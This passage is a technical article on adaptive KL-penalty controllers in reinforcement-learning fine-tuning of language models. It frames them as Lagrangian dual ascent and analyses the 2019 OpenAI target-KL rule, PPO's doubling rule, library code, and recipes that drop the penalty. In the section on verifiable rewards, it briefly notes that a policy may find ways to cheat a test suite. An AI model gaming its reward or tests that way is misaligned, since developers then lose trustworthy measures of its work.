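# Adaptive KL controllers in language model fine-tuning as constrained optimization

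## The KL penalty, the KL constraint and the multiplier that links them

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring rule may be a second network that predicts human preferences, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. During reinforcement learning, an adaptive KL controller tracks how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, and raises or lowers a penalty on that movement to keep the distance near a target the developer has chosen.

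Without such a limit, a model can become over-optimized for its reward and may repeat itself, switch languages, or produce tidy mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers, as Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reward maximization alone is a flawed objective for a language model, because it collapses the model into a degenerate distribution without the original's variety.

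Suppose a developer wants the fine-tuned model to stay within a distance of 10 from the original. The usual training objective does not let the developer set this distance directly. The developer can only adjust a penalty coefficient, β, and cannot know in advance what distance a given β will produce. Finding the β that keeps the model within the chosen distance is a constrained optimization problem.

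### What KL measures

The model in training is the policy, π. For each prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every response y. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from an earlier stage, most often the one that came out of training on example answers. KL divergence (KL for short) compares the two on responses that the policy itself writes:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π

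E is the average, taken here over both prompts and responses. KL is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. At a KL of 10 nats, the geometric mean of the ratio between the policy's probability for its own responses and the reference model's probability for them is about 22,000.

KL is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two models changes its value. Suppose a reference model answers a certain prompt with A half the time and B half the time, and a policy only ever answers A. The KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is small given that the policy has lost one of the two answers. If the models are swapped, the KL is infinite. The penalty in reinforcement learning uses the first direction, so it is large for behaviour that was improbable under the reference model and small for behaviour that the policy has dropped. The direction therefore matters when interpreting claims that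 forgetting tracks KL. Lambert reports such a result from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, with a very close fit (R² = 0.96), but they use the other direction, with the original model first.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The KL for a whole response is therefore the expected sum of the KLs at each token. At a steady 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 10 nats and a 400-token response has a KL of 20. In *ARES*, a method for training models that reason over images and text, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) derive their controller for the sum and then run it on a per-token average. A developer who sets a KL target has to know which of the two the code measures.

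The KL can be measured from the reference model, which gives the policy's drift, or from the previous policy, which gives the size of its latest step. Many methods limit only the step. *TROLL* (2025), for instance, caps the KL at each token from the previous policy, with a multiplier of its own. Practice has been moving toward limiting only the step. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on current methods, Lambert reports that the recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi models have no penalty on drift from a reference model, and that attention has shifted to the gap between the model in training and the copy that generated its training responses. Limiting each step may help stability, but it doesn't limit drift, as some numbers below will show.

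### A limit and a price

The usual training objective charges for drift:

maximize E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward and β is a price, in units of reward per nat. What the developer asked for is a limit:

maximize E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ d

with d = 10. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, sets the two problems side by side and finds the same family of solutions for both. What joins them is the Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the objective by means of a multiplier, a number that charges for exceeding the limit and gives credit for staying under it:

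L(π, β) = E[r] − β (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − d), with β ≥ 0

For any fixed β, the term βd is constant, so the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian also maximizes the penalized objective. The penalty coefficient is therefore the multiplier on a KL limit, but this does not guarantee that β has the right value for the limit d.

The best policy for a given β has an explicit form:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z_β(x)

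Z_β(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula takes the reference model and tilts it towards high reward. At β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies the relative probability of a response by 2.7; at β = 0.224, by about 87. To see why no other policy does better, one can substitute the formula into the penalized objective, which for each prompt becomes

β log Z_β(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

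The first term does not depend on the policy. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula by setting derivatives to zero, and notes that as β grows the policy stays at the reference model, while as β shrinks towards zero it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference model can produce.

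It remains to find β. Write g(β) for the largest value that the Lagrangian can take at a given β, which from the expression above is

g(β) = β E[log Z_β(x)] + βd

This is the dual function. Any policy that respects the limit has KL − d at or below zero, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its expected reward. It follows that g(β) is a ceiling on the reward that any policy can earn within the limit. Every β gives such a ceiling, and the lowest one is the most informative, so the dual problem is to minimize g. Its slope turns out to be very simple:

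g′(β) = d − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)

A change in β acts on g directly, through the coefficient in the Lagrangian, and indirectly, by changing which policy is best. But a small change to a policy that is already optimal makes no first-order difference, so only the coefficient survives. Stepping downhill on g with step size η, and never letting the price go negative, gives

β ← max(0, β + η (KL − d))

The price goes up when drift exceeds the limit and comes down when there is slack. This is dual ascent. (The name suits problems that begin as a minimization, where the signs flip and the dual function has to be climbed. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* works through a case of that sort.)

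At the best β, the product β(KL − d) is zero, a condition called complementary slackness. Either the limit binds, so that KL equals d and β is positive, or the best policy stays inside the limit anyway and β is zero. The second case can occur when rewards are pass or fail. If the reference model passes a test with one response in twenty, a policy that keeps only the passing responses has a KL of log 20, about 3 nats. A limit of 10 nats does not restrict that policy, so β should fall to zero. That 2026 paper, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) all pick the multiplier that makes KL equal the limit exactly, which assumes that the policy can reach the limit. A controller that treats d as a target relies on the same assumption, and if the policy cannot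 reach d, the controller keeps lowering β to no effect.

### A worked example

Suppose that for each prompt the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) shifts its mean to 1/β and leaves its variance alone. The KL between two normal distributions of variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, so

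KL = 1/(2β²), and the β that gives a KL of d is β* = 1/√(2d)

For d = 10 nats, β* is 0.224. Doubling β quarters the KL.

| β | KL from the reference model (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.894 | 0.625 | 1.12 |
| 0.447 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| 0.224 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 0.112 | 40 | 8.94 |

The average reward in the last column is √(2 KL). Mroueh proves that no policy can do better at a given KL when the rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the same bound. Raising the KL limit from d to d + 1 increases the best attainable reward by roughly 1/√(2d), which is β*. At 10 nats, one more nat adds about 0.22 units of reward. The bottom row may be unrealistic, because real rewards often have a ceiling and few reference models produce anything nine standard deviations above their own average.

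By the same arithmetic, a step that raises the average reward by 0.447 produces a policy with a KL of 0.1 nats from the previous one. Ten such steps in the same direction bring the average to 4.47 and the drift from the starting policy to 10 nats, whereas the KLs of the individual steps add up to only 1 nat.

If the rewards have standard deviation σ, the KL becomes σ²/(2β²), so doubling σ at the same β quadruples the KL. This is much of the reason to set a KL limit and adjust β to meet it. It also means that limiting the average KL over prompts differs from limiting the KL on each prompt. Mroueh limits the average, which calls for a single β, while Yang and colleagues limit each prompt, which generally calls for a different β on each. Suppose half the prompts have σ = 1 and half have σ = 2. A single β that holds the average KL at 10 nats gives 4 nats on each prompt in the first half and 16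 on each in the second.

### Distributions are easy, weights are not

The derivation let the policy be any probability distribution, which makes the problem convex. If a coin toss decides which of two policies to follow, the resulting mixture's expected reward is the average of theirs, and its KL is at most the average of theirs. A mixture of two policies within the KL limit is therefore also within it, and any local optimum is a global one. The reference model has a KL of zero, which is strictly inside any positive limit, so the problem satisfies Slater's condition. This ensures strong duality, meaning that the lowest value of the ceiling g(β) equals the best reward within the limit.

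But developers adjust network weights rather than choosing distributions directly, and averaging the weights of two networks does not produce a mixture of their behaviour. Chen and colleagues state the *ARES* problem for a parametrized policy, but their proof of strong duality relies on convexity over distributions. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to write database queries under constraints such as correct formatting, treats the issue more carefully. It notes that the dual problem is convex for any network, and proves that the gap between the constrained problem and its dual shrinks in proportion to the network's error in matching an arbitrary distribution. This is somewhat reassuring for large models, but the theorem constrains scores for the output and keeps the KL penalty at a fixed β. It also only bounds the gap between two optimal values, which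 does not show that gradient training will reach either.

Dual ascent as derived above requires the best policy at each β, but real training alternates small updates to the policy and to β. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that such alternating updates need not converge even when the underlying problem is convex. For limits on safety scores, they instead estimate the dual function from stored responses, solve for the multipliers, and then train the model once.

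In principle, a developer could find β for a KL limit in the same way, because g(β) depends only on rewards under the reference model. This is hard when the limit is large. In the normal example at 10 nats, the tilted policy centres on responses 4.47 standard deviations above the mean, and the reference model produces a response that good about four times in a million. An estimate from a few hundred samples per prompt would miss nearly all the responses that matter to Z_β. The calculation may well work for a small limit, but for a large one it is more practical to train, measure the KL, and correct β along the way.

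### The vocabulary of feedback control

Feedback control repeatedly corrects a setting using a measured error. A shower with a long pipe between the tap and the shower head illustrates most of its terms. The error is the difference between the temperature the bather wants and the one they feel.

Proportional control sets the tap from the present error alone. If the gain is one notch per degree, the bather sets the tap ten notches towards hot from neutral when the water is ten degrees too cold. When the error reaches zero, the tap is back in neutral, so if neutral is too cold, a lasting error remains. Integral control sets the tap from the sum of past errors, so the bather keeps turning towards hot while the water is cold and stops once it is right. This removes the lasting error, but hot water takes time to travel through the pipe. By the time it arrives, the bather has turned too far, and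 the temperature rises past the target (overshoot). The bather then turns back too far, and the temperature swings back and forth (oscillation). The problem is worse if the boiler has not yet lit, because the bather's turns accumulate without effect (windup) and then all take effect at once when it starts. Derivative control responds to how fast the error is changing, so the bather eases off early when the water warms quickly. A PID controller adds the three together.

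Dual ascent is integral control, because as long as β stays above zero, its value after k updates is the starting value plus η times the sum of all past errors KL − d. The step size η is the controller's gain. The policy introduces a delay, since it needs many training steps to respond to a new β.

Too high a gain causes oscillation even when the policy responds to β without delay. In the normal example with a target of d = 10 nats, suppose that β starts at 0.3 and the policy reaches its optimum before each update. With η = 0.01, the KL runs 5.6, 7.7, 9.3, 9.9, 10.0. With η = 0.03, it runs 5.6, 18.0, 3.0, 12.8, 6.3, 17.2 and does not settle. The slope of the KL curve is −1/β³, or about −89 nats per unit of β at the target, so each update multiplies a small error by 1 − 89η. Errors therefore shrink only if η is below about 0.022. At a target of 50 nats, where β* is 0.1, the slope is −1,000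 and η must be below 0.002, so a gain that works for one target can fail for another.

Changing β by a percentage avoids this particular trap. The *ARES* controller, like the one OpenAI introduced in 2019, multiplies β by a factor that depends on the relative error:

β ← β (1 + α (KL/d − 1))

Chen and colleagues call this stochastic dual ascent. It moves β in the same direction as dual ascent, but its effective step size is αβ/d, which changes with β. With this step size, each update in the normal example multiplies a small error by 1 − 2α, regardless of the target or the spread of the rewards. This still assumes that the policy responds fully before the next update.

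## The target-KL controller OpenAI introduced in 2019

The rule that multiplies β by a factor depending on the relative error comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), one of the first attempts to train a language model on human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a chosen style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, people picked the best of four responses. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy then trained against that model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy through many small updates.

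The objective included the usual penalty, β times the KL from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to preserve some variety in the responses and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's predictions were valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

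### The rule and its purpose

For some of the experiments they let β vary. With d as the target KL, the update is

e_t = clip((KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − d)/d, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

The clip function keeps values within its two bounds. With a target of 10 nats, a measured KL of 11 raises β by 1%. A KL of 12 raises it by 2%, and so does a KL of 100. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) had already described an adaptive penalty, with a coefficient that doubles or halves to control the size of each update. Ziegler and colleagues used theirs to control total drift from the original model.

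OpenAI introduced the controller because models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. A policy that drifts further from the initial model can usually get more reward.

In theory, a given reward and a given β have one best policy, and therefore one KL, so runs that end at different KLs have either trained against different reward models or stopped short of the best policy. Stopping short probably explains much of the difference, because Ziegler and colleagues measured such a shortfall directly. In a mock version of the sentiment task, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews stood in for the human judges, so the true reward was known. They estimated the best attainable reward at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). Policies trained on 2 million continuations,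 the number in the main experiments, fell significantly below that optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. At larger KLs, they could not draw enough samples to estimate the optimum.

OpenAI set KL targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing, 10 for positive sentiment and 8 for learning curves in the mock task. The style policies wrote 24 tokens at a time, so 6 and 10 nats come to about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. For summarization, OpenAI instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. It had scaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model, as in the normal example. In that example, these coefficients would permit drifts of 50 and 556 nats. Real runs presumably stopped far short of 556 nats, but the calculation shows that it is hard to infer drift from a coefficient.

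### Why the rule is dual ascent

Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a "log-space proportional controller". The name fits the change in log β, which is proportional to the error. But β itself is what acts on the policy, and β depends on every error since training began. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log β_{t+1} = log β_t + log(1 + 0.1 e_t)

The product 0.1 e_t always lies between −0.02 and 0.02. In that range, log(1 + 0.1 e_t) differs from 0.1 e_t by at most about 0.0002. After T updates, then,

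log β_T ≈ log β_0 + 0.1 (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{T−1})

This is integral control of log β, with a gain of 0.1. A proportional controller would set log β to log β_0 + 0.1 e_t, which would keep β within about 2% of its starting value for the whole run and return it to that value whenever the KL was on target. The developer would therefore need to know a suitable β in advance.

The connection with dual ascent takes one more step. Ordinary dual ascent adds η(KL − d) to β. That update is the β that minimizes

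g′(β_t)(β − β_t) + (β − β_t)²/(2η)

where g is the dual function, the ceiling on reward that each β implies. The first term favours moving downhill on g, and the second charges for moving far. Squared distance treats a move from 0.01 to 0.11 as no larger than a move from 1 to 1.1, although the first multiplies the price elevenfold. A measure better suited to positive numbers is β log(β/β_t) − β + β_t, which is a version of KL divergence for single quantities. With this in place of the squared distance, the problem becomes to minimize

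g′(β_t)(β − β_t) + (β log(β/β_t) − β + β_t)/η

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(β/β_t) = −η g′(β_t). Since g′(β_t) = d − KL, the update is

β_{t+1} = β_t exp(η (KL − d))

This update is the exponentiated-gradient form of dual ascent. If η is 0.1/d, the exponent is 0.1 times the relative error. Because exp(x) is close to 1 + x for small x, the update then approximately matches OpenAI's rule when the KL is within 20% of the target.

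Further from the target, the clip shortens the step but cannot reverse it. A small update changes g by approximately

g′(β_t)(β_{t+1} − β_t) = −0.1 β_t e_t (KL − d)

The clipped error e_t always has the same sign as KL − d, so this change is never positive. Every small enough update with a nonzero error therefore lowers the dual function, as long as the KL in the formula is that of the best policy for the current β.

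*ControlVAE* (2020) makes a similar identification for variational autoencoders, generative models whose training objective also contains a KL term. It writes down the Lagrangian for a KL target, notes that the derivative with respect to the multiplier is the KL error, and treats the multiplier method as a special case of its own feedback controller. The additive form is standard in constrained training of language models, according to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

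### Where the match is inexact

The proof needs the KL of the best policy for the current β, but training only provides the observed KL of the current policy. Ziegler and colleagues took only four gradient steps per batch, one on each pass over it. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives the additive update for a KL budget on a different class of policies. It also has to use the observed KL, because the KL at the optimum has no closed form. Both methods therefore follow the slope of the Lagrangian at the current policy rather than the slope of g.

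Incomplete optimization also changes the meaning of the final β. At a true optimum, β is the extra reward that one more nat of drift would add. In a run that stops early, β is only the coefficient that kept a still-changing policy near d nats. Runs with two different seeds can end at the same KL with different values of β and different rewards. The controller equalizes only KL, which is the quantity Ziegler and colleagues wanted to equalize.

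Dividing the error by d is harmless, because it only rescales the step. The clip is less innocent when measurements are uneven. Suppose the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 9 in three batches out of four and 17 in the fourth. The average is 11, above the target. The clipped errors are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, which sum to −0.1, so the controller lowers β and allows more drift. (There is also a tiny downward bias in the rule itself, since a 2% rise followed by a 2% fall leaves β 0.04% lower. Feedback makes up for it at the cost of an average clipped error of at most 0.002.)

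Sampling alone is unlikely to cause swings as large as 9 to 17 in batches this size. In the normal example at 10 nats, the log ratio for a single response has a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats. The mean over the 1,024 responses in a style-task batch therefore has a standard error of 0.14 nats, or 1.4% of the target. Smaller batches and heavier tails would increase this error.

The multiplicative form also cannot bring β to zero. When the KL limit does not bind, additive dual ascent lowers β to zero and keeps it there, whereas OpenAI's rule keeps shrinking β by up to 2% at each update. The remaining penalty soon becomes too small to noticeably affect the policy. But if the KL later rises above the target, a β that has fallen a hundredfold needs about 233 updates to recover.

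### How fast β can move

With a gain of 0.1 and a clip at 0.2, β changes by at most 2% per update, however far the KL is from the target. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 116 updates, since 1.02^116 is about 10. Two million responses in batches of 1,024 make roughly 1,950 batches, so with one update per batch, a tenfold rise takes about 6% of the run. Without the clip, a KL five times the target would raise β by 40% in one update.

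The controller looks more than fast enough for a run of that length. In the normal example, with a target of 10 nats, a starting β of 0.3 and a policy that responds fully to each change, the KL starts at 5.6 nats. It reaches 8.0 after nine updates and 9.8 after twenty, which is about 1% of the run. Correcting a starting β that was wrong by a factor of a hundred would take only 12% of the run.

In a short run, the controller can change β only by a limited amount. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with β starting at 0.1. The runs lasted 64,000 steps, with a policy update every 1,280 steps, or 50 updates in all. If the controller acts once per update, a gain of 0.1 keeps β between 0.036 and 0.27 throughout the run, and a gain of 0.2 keeps it between 0.013 and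 0.71. They tested several per-token KL targets and scored the continuations on sentiment and perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. Their results with PPO, averaged over five seeds, were as follows.

| Target KL per token (nats) | Target over 48 tokens (nats) | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 0.489 | 32.2 |
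| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.546 | 33.1 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.594 | 33.8 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| No penalty | n/a | 0.838 | 41.9 |

The difference in sentiment between the targets of 0.05 and 0.1 is smaller than the variation between seeds. Removing the penalty has a far larger, harmful effect, since the policy learned to write phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt. The middle rows may be similar partly because the controller's range is limited. With a target of 0.1 and the smaller gain, β could not have been much below 0.036, even if reaching the target required it. These results show that the choice of target matters, but they do not establish that the runs reached their targets.

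### The rule in later libraries

It is unclear which gain those runs used. Ramamurthy and colleagues write that they generally set it to 0.2, but the code of RL4LMs, the library they released with the paper, fixes it at 0.1. The clip is the same as OpenAI's, and if the developer sets no target, β stays at its initial value. A test at the end of the file gives the controller a KL of −0.2, a value that an estimate from samples can take even though a true KL divergence is never negative. The controller handles it like any other low value and cuts β by 2%.

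Other libraries replace the fixed gain with a ratio. In LightRFT, as OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* shows, the update is

β ← β (1 + e × n_steps/horizon)

with the error e again clipped at ±0.2. A horizon of 10,240 and an n_steps of 1,024 reproduce OpenAI's gain of 0.1. If n_steps counts responses, this is a sensible refinement, because β then moves at the same rate per response whatever the batch size. Halving the batch halves the maximum change per update and doubles the number of updates.

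A comment in the code defines n_steps as the number of training steps taken. A developer who counts each update as one step and keeps a horizon of about 10,000 gets a gain of 0.0001. β could then rise by no more than about 4% in 1,950 updates, so the penalty would be nearly static. Making n_steps too large relative to the horizon is worse in principle. If it is five times the horizon, one update with a clipped error of −0.2 sets β to exactly zero, and it stays there because every later update only multiplies it. With a larger ratio, the same error makes β negative.

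TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has an *AdaptiveKLController* that takes the same three settings. Its documentation credits Ziegler and colleagues and describes the horizon as a scaling factor for how aggressively the coefficient changes. The update method takes a list of KL values, with no separate step count, and can write the new coefficient directly into the model object. The mathematics is the same whichever library a developer uses, with log β accumulating the clipped error. But the same target can produce very different behaviour depending on the horizon, which few papers report.

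LightRFT also offers a fixed controller, with the same interface and an update method that does nothing. Practice has largely moved that way.

### Static coefficients, then none

TRL, a widely used library for fine-tuning language models, still had an adaptive KL controller in version 0.11.4. Lambert notes that its developers deleted the controller when they rewrote the library, and that open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, now applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss. Many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty.

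*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides some of the evidence behind this shift. Its experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained the policy against a less accurate proxy. Varying the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A larger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run earlier would have. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the remaining reinforcement learning experiments set it to zero. According to the paper, this finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

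If the finding holds generally, a target-KL controller only sets how far a run drifts from the original model, and does not change how much reward the run earns at a given KL. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to control drift so that they could compare seeds. In that case, a developer could get much the same result by monitoring the KL and stopping training when it reaches the target.

The switch from learned reward models to verifiable rewards also mattered. A learned reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. A test suite for code does not degrade in that way, although a policy may still find ways to cheat it. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization, and shows a run of about a million episodes with β at zero in which the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates. A single run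 is weak evidence, but it shows that the KL does not always grow out of control without a penalty.

Developers give several other reasons for dropping the KL penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026), on training a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs, argues that the penalty would hold the policy back from behaviours its base model rarely produces, such as answering at once or cutting its reasoning short. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) was trained without the penalty because its two H100 processors did not have enough memory to hold a reference model alongside the policy. The report on *GLM-5* (2026), a large model for coding and agent work, says the penalty was dropped "to accelerate RL improvement".

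Moonshot AI's Kimi models also lack a penalty on drift, though this is less obvious because their training objective still contains a log ratio between two policies. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that Kimi K1.5 and K2 reset the reference in that ratio to the current policy as training proceeds, so the term restrains each step but not the total drift.

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write and refine fast code for graphics processors over several turns. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. After enough training, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. The original model always opened its reasoning with "Okay," but the trained one drifted into openings such as "Okay Amigos". The share of these odd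 openings started to rise around step 48, about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared.

Baronio and colleagues first tried KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but the penalty slowed learning and did not make training more stable. In their plot comparing coefficients of 0.001 and zero, the reward levels off at 0.001. They had more success limiting the size of each gradient and normalizing the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length, which together delayed the nonsense until step 100. They lacked the computing power to run more exhaustive ablations.

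A milder result comes from *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and that the final recipe set β to zero. The recipe instead masks a token when its probability differs too much between the copy of the model that generated it and the copy in training. Lambert also reports that instabilities grew once an episode passed ten turns and were absent below five.

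At least one clear result points in the other direction. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty easily led to collapse, and that a β as small as 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests that the nature of its spatial reasoning problems may be the cause.

Response length may explain part of why these findings seem to conflict when only their coefficients are compared. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and its standard loss averages both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of a response. β therefore still sets the penalty per nat of KL over the whole response, measured in standard deviations of reward. Baronio and colleagues allowed responses of 16,384 tokens. At a steady 0.05 nats per token, a response of that length has a KL of about 820 nats, so a β of 0.001 gives a large penalty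 of 0.8 standard deviations. With a β of 0.0001, a 500-token response with the same drift per token has a negligible penalty of 0.0025 standard deviations, but the penalty rises to 0.5 if the policy collapses into text that diverges by 10 nats per token. A very small coefficient might thus guard against collapse without restraining ordinary drift, while a larger one that still looks small could restrain every long response.

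All of these comparisons use fixed coefficients. With a target-KL controller, the teams could have measured how much reward they lose by keeping the KL within a given number of nats, and whether collapse still occurs there. The *Kevin* ablation cannot settle either question, because a coefficient does not determine how far the policy drifts.

Some training still pulls the policy towards earlier models. GLM-5 went through several stages of reinforcement learning, and its developers found that training for one objective after another can erode skills the model already had. To recover those skills, they added a last stage in which the final models from earlier stages act as teachers. The policy writes responses, and each token is scored by the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's. The expected value of this score is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher. The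 last stage therefore minimized a KL divergence, even though the reasoning stage had dropped the KL penalty to learn faster.

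## PPO's rule of doubling and halving the penalty

Two years before OpenAI's target-KL controller, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* described a blunter one. It ignores the reference model and watches only the size of the latest update, KL(π_old ‖ π), where π_old is the policy just before the update. In each round the policy gathers a batch of experience and trains on it for several passes, maximizing

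E[(π/π_old) A] − β KL(π_old ‖ π)

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average in the same situation. After the last pass, the code measures the KL and compares it with a target d for a single update:

- if KL > 1.5d, β ← 2β
- if KL < d/1.5, β ← β/2

In between, β stays where it is. The new β applies to the next update, and the one that missed the target stands.

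The paper reports that some updates landed far from the target, but these were rare and β adjusted quickly. It describes 1.5 and 2 as rule-of-thumb choices, and reports that neither they nor the starting value of β mattered much.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" recommends clipping over the adaptive penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio π/π_old for any action outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. The paper compares the methods on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The best clipping setting scored 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72, so adapting β improved scores very little over keeping it fixed on these tasks. Adaptive penalties scored between 0.68 and 0.74 with targets from 0.003 to 0.03, and fixed penalties scored between 0.69 and 0.72 with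 coefficients from 1 to 10.

Even if this rule kept every update exactly at the KL target, it would not limit how far the policy drifts over many updates. In the normal-distribution example, 500 updates of 0.01 nats each, all in the same direction, leave the policy 2,500 nats from where it started. If the updates point in unrelated directions, which is possible for a policy with many dimensions, the policy ends about 5 nats away.

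Language models show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 iterations with GRPO, which clips its updates but in this experiment had no KL penalty. The KL from the reference model rose throughout training, from about 0.25 to 0.74. The policy presumably began as a copy of the reference model, with a KL of zero, so the 0.25 may partly reflect smoothing or estimation error. With PPO and a fixed penalty coefficient, the KL stayed near 0.43.

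### The rule as a controller

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the doubling and halving into counting:

log₂ β_T = log₂ β_0 + (updates above the band) − (updates below the band)

PPO's rule is integral control of log β, as in the 2019 rule, but with a much cruder error signal. KLs of 1.6 and 100 times the target both count as an error of +1. Engineers call this on-off control with a dead zone, a range of errors that produces no response. Here, β stays the same when the KL is between 0.67 and 1.5 times the target.

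Outside the dead zone, β moves in the same direction as it would under dual ascent. But the problem changes with each update, because each has its own starting policy and batch, and therefore its own best β. The rule takes one step towards the best β for the update that has just finished, then uses the result for the next update. This works if consecutive updates resemble each other.

Doubling β in one update is drastic compared with the 2019 rule, which needs at least 35 updates to do the same. But the KL from the previous policy starts at zero in every update, so no earlier excess has to be corrected, and the new β can take full effect immediately. Drift from a reference model, by contrast, carries over from one update to the next.

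The rule also lacks a theoretical guarantee of improvement. Zhao, Tang and Yao (2023), in *Policy Optimization for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a large enough penalty coefficient makes every update an improvement in continuous time. The required coefficient depends on quantities that are unknown in practice, so they use one that doubles and halves instead. They acknowledge that performance may then fall at some iterations, although it rose overall in their experiments.

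### A cycle that never settles

A simplified calculation shows how the rule can fail to settle. For a small update, the expected gain is roughly proportional to the distance moved, and the KL is roughly proportional to the distance squared. Maximizing the gain minus β times the KL then gives

KL = G/(2β²)

where G depends on the slope of the objective and on how sensitive the policy is to its weights. This is the same inverse-square law as in the normal example, so doubling β divides the KL by four.

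Suppose G stays constant and the first update has a KL of 1.6 times the target. That is above 1.5, so β doubles and the next KL is 0.4 times the target. That is below 0.67, so β halves, the KL returns to 1.6 times the target, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average KL is exactly the target, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the controller was working perfectly.

The KL can jump over the dead zone because each change of β moves it by a factor of 4, while the dead zone spans a factor of only 1.5², or 2.25. On a logarithmic scale, the dead zone covers log 2.25/log 4, or 58.5%, of each jump. If starting values of β are spread evenly in log β, the KL never settles for the remaining 41.5% of them. Instead, it alternates between a value 1.5 to 2.67 times the target and a value a quarter as large.

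Multiplying and dividing β by 1.5 would fix this, and so would widening the thresholds to 2 and ½ times the target. In general, if the rule changes β by a factor of m and the thresholds are c and 1/c times the target, the KL cannot jump over the dead zone as long as m is no larger than c.

Real training probably cycles less neatly. G changes between updates, which can knock a settled β out of the dead zone or a cycling one into it. The policy also takes a limited number of gradient steps, so its KL may respond to β less strongly than the inverse-square law predicts. If doubling β only halved the KL, no cycle could occur. The benchmark scores hint at a weak response: fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 10 should give KLs that differ by a factor of about 1,100, yet the scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.72. (It is also possible that these tasks tolerate a very wide range of update sizes.)

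### Enforcing the limit inside the update

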